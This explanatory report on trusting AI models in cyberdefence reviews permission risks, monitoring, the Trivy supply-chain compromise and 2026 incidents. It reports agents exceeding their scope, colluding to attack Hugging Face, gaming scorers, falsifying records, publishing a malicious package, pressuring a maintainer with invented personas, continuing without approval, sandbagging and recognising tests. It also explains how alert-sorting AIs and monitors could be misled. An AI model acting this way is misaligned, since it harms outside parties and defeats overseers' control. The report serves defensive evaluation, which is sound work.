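The table ranks the permissions roughly by how much damage an AI could do before a person could step in. It makes little difference here whether the AI is misaligned or an outsider has compromised it.

| Permission | Ordinary use | What a hostile or compromised AI could do |
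|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Explain an alert | Learn the network's layout and weak points, and any passwords that programs have written into the logs |
| Recommend actions | Advise staff to isolate a server | Talk a tired administrator into a harmful change, or out of a necessary one |
| Label and close alerts | Discard false alarms | Hide an intruder, or bury a real alert under invented ones |
| Take listed actions after approval | Revoke a key once a person agrees | Misdescribe an action so that a person approves it |
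| Take listed actions unasked | Isolate a laptop at night | Shut down important machines, or lock out the defenders during an attack |
| Change any system unasked | Repair, reconfigure and restore | Create accounts, install back doors, delete logs and damage backups |

To help an intruder, an AI that can only read logs needs a way to send out what it learns, which the utility can block. An AI that closes alerts can help without sending anything or changing any machine.

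Staff can recheck a random sample of closed alerts, but this works only if an intrusion sets off many of them. If staff recheck 2 per cent and the intrusion set off one alert, the chance that the sample includes it is 2 per cent. If the intrusion set off 30, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45 per cent.

An AI may also get other systems to do what it can't do itself. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes an agent that investigates faults and alerts. It can only read the logs of live systems, write documents and post in company channels, so it can draft a repair but not install one. After a model upgrade, the agent used the company's chat system to ask another copy of Claude, which could write code, to push a fix through. A human reviewer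 stopped the change.

Nothing suggests that the agent meant harm, since it was trying to get a fault fixed. But it came close to having a much higher permission than anyone had given it. Clinton concludes that a company should limit a model's access and actions, and not rely on the instructions given to the model or on beliefs about what it can do. So when the utility decides where an AI belongs in the table, it should count everything that other agents or obliging colleagues would do at the AI's request.

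### An alert on a hospital server

In a hypothetical hospital, one server holds the prescriptions for 12 wards. At 2.10 a.m. the defending AI gets an alert that a maintenance contractor's account is copying records from the server to an unfamiliar address. The engineer on call needs 20 minutes to get to a computer.

If the AI isolates the server, the copying stops and the intruder can't change anyone's dose. But the nurses lose access to the prescriptions and have to work from a paper list printed at midnight, which leaves out a patient admitted at 1 a.m. If the AI waits for the engineer, the nurses carry on as normal and the intruder has another 20 minutes.

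The AI could instead revoke the contractor's account and block the unfamiliar address, which the nurses wouldn't notice. But this works only if the intruder has no other way in. It also alerts the intruder that they have been detected.

Let p be the probability that the intrusion is real, L the harm that a real intruder would do in 20 minutes, and D the harm of 20 minutes without the server. If the only choices are isolating and waiting, isolating is better when

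p × L > D, or p > D / L.

If the hospital judges L to be five times D, the AI should isolate the server whenever it puts the probability above 20 per cent. During the morning drug round, D might be four times as high, which would raise the threshold to 80 per cent.

Doctors, nurses and managers can agree on D and L in advance, but the AI supplies p in the middle of the night, when nobody has time to check it. A hostile AI could report 5 per cent for a real intrusion or 90 per cent for an invented one. An outsider who can't break into the server might fake signs of an intrusion and trick the AI into causing the outage.

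The hospital can limit the harm by capping how much the AI can isolate, with the cap enforced by ordinary software that the AI can't change. For example, the AI could isolate any number of office laptops without asking, but only one clinical server at a time, and any nurse in charge of a ward could reconnect that server with a physical switch. The cap protects against an AI that isolates too much, but not against one that lets an intruder stay.

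### Three priorities that conflict

Security specialists divide what they protect into confidentiality, integrity and availability. In the hospital, these mean that outsiders can't read the prescriptions, nobody can alter them without permission, and nurses can see them when they need to. Isolating the server protects confidentiality and integrity but reduces availability.

Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues studied this conflict in a simulated network of 16 machines (*Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, 2026). At each of 200 steps, an attacking program and a defending agent both took an action. The defender could watch, remove malicious software, set up decoys or restore a machine. It had learned by trial and error to maximise a score whose best possible value was zero. It lost 10 points whenever the attacker disrupted a machine, one point whenever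 it restored a machine itself, and, for machines the attacker held, one point per server and about a tenth of a point per ordinary machine.

The network also had three servers that the score ignored: one for logins, one for the database and one for the public website. Mujtaba and colleagues then tried several ways of making the agent protect these servers according to a priority that its operator had chosen. One way was to mix two sets of probabilities. The trained agent gives each possible action a probability, and a separate rule gives higher probabilities to actions that serve the priority. The mixed agent chooses each action with probability

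(1 − α) × (trained agent's probability) + α × (priority rule's probability),

so α = 0 leaves the trained agent as it was, and α = 1 follows only the priority. Another version switched between the two, setting α to 1 when it saw that the attacker had hit a priority server and to 0 otherwise. For comparison, they also trained agents with a bonus for serving the priority.

These are the results with confidentiality as the priority. "Damage" is a weighted measure of successful attacks on the three servers.

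| Defender | Steps that served the priority | Original score | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only watches | 0% | −3,199 | 0.61 |
| Trained on the original score | 0% | −588 | 0.61 |
| Equal mix (α = 0.5) | 53% | −991 | 0.29 |
| Priority only (α = 1) | 100% | −3,648 | 0.27 |
| Switches when it sees an attack | 52% | −970 | 0.28 |
| Trained with a large bonus | 90% | −723 | 0.27 |

The agent trained on the original score let the attacker do as much damage to the three servers as a defender that only watched. This was expected, because Mujtaba and colleagues had deliberately left those servers out of the score, but an operator can easily make the same omission by accident. The agent that followed only the priority did worse on the original score than one that did nothing, probably because it neglected the rest of the network. It followed the priority perfectly, but this reduced the damage by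 only 0.02 compared with the equal mix.

The choice of priority also matters because each priority covers different servers. Confidentiality covers the login and database servers, integrity covers the login and website servers, and availability covers all three. The damage measure gives confidentiality a weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each. An agent that protects confidentiality leaves the website server exposed, and each successful attack there counts as 0.4 (integrity plus availability), compared with 0.8 (confidentiality plus availability) for the database server that an agent protecting integrity leaves exposed. This fits the switching agent's damage of 0.28 with confidentiality as the priority and 0.54 with integrity. If a hospital gave availability a weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each, an attack on either server would count as 0.8, and the two agents would probably score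 about the same.

The simulation leaves out the hardest part of the hospital's decision, because the defender loses one point for restoring any machine at any time of day, whether it is an office laptop or the prescription server. The switching agent reacts only one step after the attacker has hit a priority server. The training bonus stopped working as the network grew. When availability was the priority, the agent trained with the bonus served it in 89 per cent of its steps on a network of 16 machines, but in only 6 per cent on a network of 46. Real hospitals have thousands of machines, so good behaviour in a small test is weak evidence that an agent will behave well on a live network.

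"Aligned" in this work means that the agent's actions follow the operator's stated priorities. The agents are small neural networks trained for one game, and the study doesn't cover whether an agent has aims of its own. An AI aligned in this sense would be dangerous to patients if a hospital manager ranked the billing system above the prescription server. A misaligned AI could also follow the stated priorities until it had a reason not to.

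### What an AI company has to protect

An AI company needs live defence for the same reasons a hospital does, but three of its assets are unusual. One is the model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a complete copy and enough computers can run the model without the company's monitoring or restrictions. The company can't revoke a stolen copy the way it can revoke a stolen password.

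An AI company's training code is another target. A thief could use it to build a similar model. Someone who secretly altered it could do more harm, because the change might affect how the company's next model behaves, and that model may be its next defending AI.

The company also has to protect the computers on which its models run, because an intruder who controls them can use the models without taking the weights elsewhere. The intruder could also be an AI. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's own AI agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters.

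The defending AI can guard these assets without access to them. To notice an unusual attempt to copy the weights, it only needs the record of who opened the files.

### Shlegeris's argument that powerful AI makes security easier

In Redwood Research's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* (2024), Buck Shlegeris pointed out that a company with dangerously capable AI can also use that AI for its own security. He was objecting to the assumption, held by many people who worry about stolen weights, that AI companies would have to defend themselves with roughly today's methods. He was thinking more about insiders, meaning employees who steal or sabotage, than about finding software flaws, because most outside attackers start by impersonating an insider. AI would make it practical to adopt precautions that otherwise take too much human labour.

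He describes four such precautions:

- **Monitoring.** An AI sees every command an employee types, together with its context, before it runs. It blocks very suspicious commands and alerts a colleague, and marks mildly suspicious ones for later review.
- **Trust displacement.** Employees give up the power to type such commands at all. They describe what they need in English to an administrator AI, which does it for them. A spy would then have to persuade the AI to write something harmful, which Shlegeris hopes is harder than slipping a subtle command past a monitor.
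- **Fine-grained permissions.** Each program and person gets access to exactly what the job requires. Tools for this already exist, but Shlegeris says that hardly anyone outside the military uses the strictest ones, because writing and debugging the rules is so tedious. An AI could do it quickly.
- **Investigation.** Companies already detect far more odd events than their staff can look into. An AI could look into all of them.

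He admits that a spy might use a jailbreak, which is text that gets a model to ignore its rules. But the spy can't practise on the company's own system without risking discovery. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of working, and the company catches and fires a spy who fails, the spy succeeds 1 time in 100. An attacker who could try 100 times without consequences would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. The company can also hide any text that a suspect could have written. At the water utility, the AI that reads the login records could do without the device name, where an intruder would plant an instruction.

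The argument assumes that the AI is trusted, which Shlegeris defines as not intentionally trying to subvert the security measures. He acknowledges that scheming models, which secretly pursue their own aims, could sabotage all of this. A company worried about scheming would need other measures too, mostly sting operations that give the model a staged chance to misbehave. He thinks the argument would mostly survive, but he put off explaining why. He also suggests using trusted models to watch untrusted ones as they would watch employees. This still requires at least one model that the company has good reason to trust.

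The four precautions need different amounts of trust in the AI. Fine-grained permissions need the least, because the AI produces written rules that people can read in advance and ordinary software enforces. A hostile AI might slip in one rule that is too generous, but it would leave evidence. Monitoring and investigation need more, since the AI can let a real theft pass. Trust displacement needs the most, because it takes dangerous powers away from a few hundred employees, who would have had to conspire to use them together, and gives all those powers to one AI.

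Shlegeris says he is very unsure whether these methods would radically reduce the overall risk, but he thinks it should be possible to drastically reduce the risk of insiders stealing large amounts of data.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic do now

When Shlegeris wrote, he didn't think AI companies were planning such measures. OpenAI and Anthropic now use AI for much of their monitoring and investigation. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, writes that AI sorts almost all of the company's initial security alerts before any human sees them. OpenAI increasingly connects these alerts to limited automatic responses, while people remain responsible for the decisions with the greatest impact.

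Brockman advises other organisations to move more slowly. He says they should begin by having an AI review old, resolved alerts with read-only access, while a person makes every decision. The AI would move on to live alerts later, and in the last stage he mentions, it would close narrowly defined false alarms by itself. Leaving that step until last is sensible, because an AI can hide a lot by closing alerts.

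He gave an AI far more freedom on his own website. The AI found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes. When he asked it to fix them, it changed his security settings and moved the site to a different hosting service within an hour. A mistake on a personal website matters far less than one on a hospital's prescription server.

OpenAI also watches its own models as they train and work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. The system pages the safety, security and research teams if it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false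 alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This suits an AI company, where pausing a training run costs money but rarely hurts anyone. At the hospital, the same rule would cut off the prescriptions whenever the engineer was slow to respond.

In Anthropic's CLUE tool, Claude looks at every alert first. It searches the company's chat messages, documents and code for an explanation, labels the alert and states how confident it is. An investigation that would take hours by hand takes three or four minutes. The chat messages help Claude recognise planned maintenance, but an intruder with an employee's account could post a false maintenance notice.

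Anthropic reports that the share of alerts that turn out to be false has fallen from about one in three to 7 per cent. Its analysts therefore waste less time, but the figure doesn't show whether the AI discards real attacks. Suppose 300 alerts arrive and 100 are false. If the AI discards 85 of the false ones, analysts get 215 alerts, of which 15, or 7 per cent, are false. If it discards 86 false alerts and 20 real ones, analysts get 194, of which 14 are false, which is also 7 per cent. Anthropic acknowledges that accuracy is harder to measure than speed. Its team reviews the AI's labels, records disagreements and keeps a transcript of every investigation, so a later audit could find a real attack that the AI had dismissed.

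Both companies therefore already let AI decide how alerts look to the people who act on them, which is one of the more sensitive permissions. There is pressure to give AI more. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* warns that fleets of attacking agents can exploit weaknesses long before defenders who wait for a person can respond. OpenAI sells defensive AI, so it benefits if customers believe this, but an attack that takes minutes would indeed be over before the hospital's engineer logged in.

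### When the guard and the guarded are related

OpenAI expects that AI models will soon do most security work, "including defending against other models". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks defenders will need "powerful, aligned AI" to stop rogue agents in real time (quoted in Willison, 2026). Alignment matters here because a company's most capable guard is usually its own latest model, or a close relative of the model it is guarding.

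At Anthropic, Claude writes about 80 per cent of the code for the company's products and systems, and also sorts security alerts through a system called CLUE. Suppose a Claude agent makes a harmful change to the code, and CLUE detects the unusual network traffic it causes. If somebody tricked the agent with a planted instruction, the same instruction may work on CLUE. If the agent was mistaken about what is safe, CLUE may make the same mistake. If training gave the agent hidden aims, CLUE may share them and so have a reason to close the alert.

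Clinton says that Anthropic's code-review agents don't share biases and blind spots, because each has a narrow task. Narrow tasks do help prevent oversights, since an agent that looks only at passwords is less likely to get distracted. They also make it harder to mislead every agent with one piece of text. But if all the agents run on Claude, giving them different instructions won't remove a weakness that comes from Claude's training. Anthropic also tests new reviewers by trying to slip malicious changes past them, sends a record of every agent's actions to its security monitoring, and treats its agents as a new kind of insider threat.

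A company could choose a guard less closely related to the model it watches. An older, weaker model may be easier to trust, but it may not understand what a newer one is doing. Another developer's model would be more independent, as with a second bug-finder, but few companies would send a rival logs describing their most valuable secrets. A company can avoid this problem by running a model that anyone can download on its own machines. Brockman says such models are only a few months behind the best in hacking ability, so one could give the alerts a second reading.

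Guards that aren't language models also help, just as plain fuzzers help find flaws. OpenAI's small detectors read the model's internal activity, so they don't depend on the model's reports about itself. A firewall can block large outgoing transfers no matter which model started them.

### The compromise of the Trivy scanner

Security tools attract attackers because they have wide access and their owners seldom suspect them. Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security, searches software for known vulnerabilities. Many organisations run it automatically whenever they change their code, on machines that also hold passwords and keys.

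According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers got hold of a privileged credential for the Trivy project in late February 2026. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, and on 19 March the attackers used their remaining access to publish altered versions of Trivy. These stole secrets from the machines they ran on and then carried out the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected. Aqua removed the altered versions within about three hours, but the attackers got back in and published more on 22 March. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned customers who had downloaded certain versions between 19 and 23 March that the attackers might have the customers' keys.

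*TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) cites the security company Mandiant's estimate that the wider campaign affected more than 1,000 online software services. Mercor, an AI company, was the first victim to confirm publicly that it had been affected.

The European Commission was another victim. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, has high confidence that the intruders got in through Trivy, which the Commission had received through its normal software updates. On 19 March they obtained a key to one of the Commission's cloud accounts and used it to create a second key, which would have kept working if the Commission had revoked only the first. They took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, including names, email addresses and some messages, from the websites of up to 71 Commission departments and other EU bodies.

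Aqua says it has no sign that the attack reached its paid products. It builds them on separate systems and adds changes from the free version only after a delay and a security review. A company could delay and review updates to its defending AI in the same way. CERT-EU also advises giving automated tools only the permissions they need, so that an attacker who compromises one can steal fewer keys. This is harder with a defending AI than with a scanner, because an AI that isolates machines and revokes credentials needs powerful keys. The company can at least issue each key for a single task and let it expire within minutes.

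The Commission's security staff discovered the intrusion on 24 March, five days after it began, when they received alerts about misuse of the account and unusually heavy network traffic. They revoked the keys the next day. Trivy had no part in producing or sorting those alerts. If an AI had sorted the alerts and the attackers had compromised it, they could have made it mark the traffic as a routine backup.

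## Judging whether the models used for defence can be trusted

A company that lets an AI read its source code, write its patches and sort its alerts needs reason to believe the AI will use this access on the company's behalf. Good results aren't enough, because an AI that hides five flaws gets the same score as one that overlooks five. The company can ask for four other kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show about intent | What it can't show |
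|---|---|---|
| The developer's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as the developer intends | How often the model misbehaves in situations the developer thought to build | What it does in situations nobody thought of, or when it recognises a test |
| Evaluations by outsiders | The same, from people who have no model to sell | Rare behaviour, since outsiders usually manage few runs |
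| Records of past use | What the model did when it had real access | What it noticed and never mentioned |
| Inspection of the model's internals, the numbers it computes as it works | Signs that its stated reasons don't match what it is processing | A list of its aims |

Intent is harder to test than skill. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that a skill test only has to show what a model can do, while an alignment test has to establish whether the model will misbehave when it has the opportunity. Several models had such opportunities in 2026, mostly because of human error.

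### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. Each agent had to exploit one specified vulnerability in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI agents, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to investigate the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran their own code on its servers.

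About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, and OpenAI had switched off its anti-hacking filters for the exercises. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and their instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified vulnerability in each program. But ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be exploited this way. Many of the agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, including by seeking information on Hugging Face's servers about how it worked.

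Of the 1,200 agents, 700 (58 per cent) joined the attack, but this percentage understates how readily they joined, because not all of them were active when it began. Of the 533 that were active, more than 90 per cent quickly took part, although they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. The 700 were at most a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI launched, since most agents never found the others.

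OpenAI already had records that could have alerted it to its models' behaviour. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company has traced the behaviour back to May and concluded that alignment failed as much as security did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

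Such records are also hard to review. METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so it gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled the team. Some agents had also falsified small parts of their own records. A company that asks for a defending AI's history should therefore find out who or what reviewed it.

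### Anthropic's models on the open internet

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. In August it found a fourth, from January. An outside partner had built all the exercises. The instructions said the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the instructions listed the systems that the model could attack, and the usual filters against hacking were off.

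In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package to the public library where most Python programs get their components. Fifteen outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that check new packages, but one firm's machine leaked a credential, which the model used to get into a live database.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Several experiments led it to withdraw this explanation in September and admit that it had relied too much on Claude's stated beliefs. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, the copies classified 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its steps.

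The researchers also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, and added signs that the target was real. These signs raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays with or without them. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route.

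The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company, but assumed it could attack because the company shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but it carried on in most replays.

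Inspecting the models' internals added little beyond weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. One of the tools translates a model's internal activity into paragraphs of English, which can contain fabrications. Anthropic still trusts a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than these tools, even though it had just found that reasoning to be biased. For now, a company shouldn't treat a clean result from these tools as proof that a defending AI is honest.

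Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. An earlier model had also shown its most worrying behaviour only after testing. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff use that model widely as an agent, but the behaviour appeared only afterwards, when the company monitored that use.

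### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's evidence comes from an exercise in which it had deliberately opened the internet connection. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

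AISI had switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI says the instructions named the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes went outside the exercise even when they had everything they needed to solve it.

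In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the change, much as the accounts around Jia Tan had pressured the maintainer of XZ Utils. The maintainer refused. AISI found that no harm resulted, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

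Nine runs out of 43 is 21 per cent. If the runs were independent, the true rate for Mythos 5 under these conditions would probably lie between 11 and 35 per cent. They weren't fully independent, because later agents reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind, so the uncertainty is larger.

AISI's follow-up in October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the exercise in simulation. The researchers found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people, which makes the behaviour harder to dismiss as confusion. Other developers' models showed a similar but weaker pattern. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, AISI repeatedly told the model that its target was a real person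 with no connection to the test, and the rate of attacks didn't fall. Anthropic's explicit statement had worked much better in its own replays, so a company can't count on any particular wording.

Anthropic also examined the attack on the open-source project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic considers the behaviour severe.

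These findings bear directly on cyberdefence because Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 for defensive work. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Anthropic offers the model only through Project Glasswing, without the filters built into Fable 5, the related public model. Omitting them makes sense because a filter that blocks hacking also blocks much of a security tester's work. Anthropic says Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three main incidents, but those filters don't protect a utility whose supplier uses Mythos 5.

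### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

AISI then built a simulation of the summer's incidents and used it to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in the simulation more often than OpenAI's previous models. A supply-chain attack reaches a target through software the target relies on.

According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Astra sometimes asked for permission, received no approval and continued anyway. This may be the most troubling detail for a defending AI, because a hospital that lets an AI isolate a server only after a doctor agrees is relying on the AI to wait, unless ordinary software enforces the rule.

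OpenAI's own tests were more favourable, finding Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work. These results and AISI's can both be correct, because the tests put the model in different situations. But Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, as saying that a fall from a high rate of specific misbehaviours to almost none looks like "papering over specific problems", with the underlying drives still in place. AISI's results fit his suspicion, since Astra did worse than its predecessors in a situation where OpenAI evidently hadn't fixed the behaviour.

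OpenAI has since added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. OpenAI tells readers to weigh the clean results against the failures that remain, the findings on whether the model recognises when it is being tested, and the limits of monitoring.

### Too much zeal, or a disposition to deceive

All these agents were working on attack exercises. How far their behaviour counts against a defending AI depends on what caused it.

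They may simply have pursued their tasks too hard. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight, and AISI also says the agents acted to solve the exercise. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when researchers reminded it of the permitted scope immediately before a harmful step, 40 per cent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier, and never without a reminder. A model that gets carried away by what it is doing is a simpler explanation for this than a model with a secret plan, though either could behave this way.

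If the AI misbehaves because it is too eager to succeed at its task, the company can predict that its defence is at risk wherever breaking a rule improves the AI's score. AISI has found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. An AI scored on whether its patch passes a test might suppress the program's crash report instead of repairing the flaw, and an AI that must clear its queue by morning might close real alerts. But an AI that scores points for every flaw it reports would gain nothing by hiding the login flaw.

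Zeal explains the Hugging Face attack less well, because some agents there volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of success so that others could learn from the results. METR thinks agents joined the attack partly because they believed the research would be broadly useful and were inclined to help their "peers". One researcher suggested that this inclination came from training in which agents had to cooperate. If so, the cause is innocent, but an AI company still wouldn't want the inclination in an AI whose job is to report other AIs.

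There is also some evidence that Mythos 5 is dishonest with its operators. Anthropic interrupted the model at various points and asked whether its actions could cause real harm. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of ordinary answers, but in 27 per cent of answers that the researchers described as private notes no operator would read. Anthropic calls the effect small and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Even so, an AI that gives its operators a more reassuring account than it gives in private is a bad choice for sorting alerts.

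Evidence that the agents had a long-term hidden aim is much weaker. They used whatever access they gained to pursue a flag or a better score, and didn't visibly save it for later. An AI that kept security flaws secret for later use would behave quite differently, and exercises like these might never expose it. Eagerness to complete the task probably explains most of what happened, but the agents' willingness to deceive people and side with other agents could carry over into defensive work.

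None of these incidents involved an AI that was assigned to find flaws and knowingly left one out of its report. The Hugging Face incident comes closest. According to OpenAI, which operated the agents, they found and exploited vulnerabilities in its shared infrastructure, but nobody had asked them to report such vulnerabilities.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether models work honestly for their owners. The researchers gave four models the role of coding assistants inside an AI company and looked for signs that the models were sabotaging safety research. The researchers confirmed no sabotage. This is mildly encouraging for patching, which is similar work, though the models tested are older than the ones in the summer's incidents.

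### How many clean trials would be enough

Suppose the company stages n opportunities for the AI to misbehave, and it behaves well every time. If it really misbehaves at a rate p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still consistent with the record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05
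n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

The table applies this to the earlier example of an AI that finds 990 flaws, and to a national programme that finds 100,000.

| Clean trials | Highest plausible rate | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | About 10 of 990 flaws withheld |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About one of 990 flaws withheld |
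| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About one of 100,000 flaws withheld |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | About 10 harmful acts in 10 million decisions |

Published tests are far smaller than this. In AISI's exercise, the five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs between them. That is about nine runs per model, so a typical one could still misbehave in up to 28 per cent of runs (calculated with the exact formula, because the 3/n approximation is too rough for so few runs).

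A company can afford to run a few thousand trials, but somebody has to check them. If a person needed five minutes per trial, checking 3 million trials would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. At that scale, the company would have to give most of the checking to another AI, and would then depend on that AI's honesty.

The trials also have to give the model a real opportunity to misbehave. After its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million. However, Anthropic's first scan found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million transcripts, and in most of those the model probably had no reason to attack anyone. In AISI's exercise, where the task was hard and the model had open internet access, Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in about one run in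 five.

Tests with planted flaws have the same limit, since an AI that withholds only dangerous flaws can pass any number of tests that use harmless ones. The company also can't assume that a model's record still applies when the developer releases a new version.

The bound also assumes that the AI behaves alike in tests and in use. Suppose it recognises a share s of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other trials count, and the bound becomes

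p ≈ 3 / (n × (1 − s)).

If the AI recognises 99 per cent of 3 million trials, only the other 30,000 count, and the bound rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. If it recognises all of them, the trials give no bound. The company doesn't know what share the AI recognises, so it can't correct for this by running a fixed number of extra trials.

### Models that recognise tests or hide ability

A test environment can contain many clues about where an agent is running. In April, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment and tried to hide from the agent where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. Souly and colleagues found that two of their models could tell tests from real use when asked.

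This makes it hard to interpret the improvement in Anthropic's newer models. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their environment was simulated. They might have left a real target alone, or found a reason to call it simulated too, as Mythos 5 did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they recognise the test.

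Mythos 5 justified attacks on real targets by calling them part of a test. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that a model will behave well because it thinks it is being tested. A defending AI that mistook the utility's network for an exercise could shut down the pumps to see what happened. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that the situation isn't real.

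A model can also hide its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. If the AI scored low on a test of finding memory errors, it would have an excuse for leaving the login flaw out of its report.

In December 2025, AISI published an experiment on ten methods of detecting models that underperform on purpose. One team trained some models to do this, and another tried to pick them out from honest ones. The second team couldn't reliably tell them apart, because a model that convincingly imitates a weaker one gives the same answers as a model that really is weaker. Training a suspect model on a single correct example restored its full performance, but this sometimes improved honest models too, so a jump in the score didn't prove deception. The method is still useful for measuring ability. A software company usually can't retrain a model it rents, but it can ask the developer to do this before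 reporting a score.

### What to ask the supplier

The software company should ask for test results on the exact version it will use, with the same filters and permissions. It should also ask how many trials gave the model a real chance to misbehave, since a misbehaviour rate of zero means little without that number.

Some of the tests should involve defensive work that the AI can't complete honestly. Anthropic has added an exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. The software company can do something similar, for example by asking the AI to reproduce a flaw that doesn't exist, or to repair a real flaw without editing the only file that contains it. An honest AI will report that it failed. If the AI instead fakes a crash or edits the forbidden file, the company will have learned something important in an afternoon about whether to trust it.

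The supplier should also keep a record of incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log misbehaviour systematically and to investigate the motives behind the most serious cases, ideally with independent researchers. A supplier with a long, detailed log may be safer than one with an empty log, because a log can be empty when incidents have been missed. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident.

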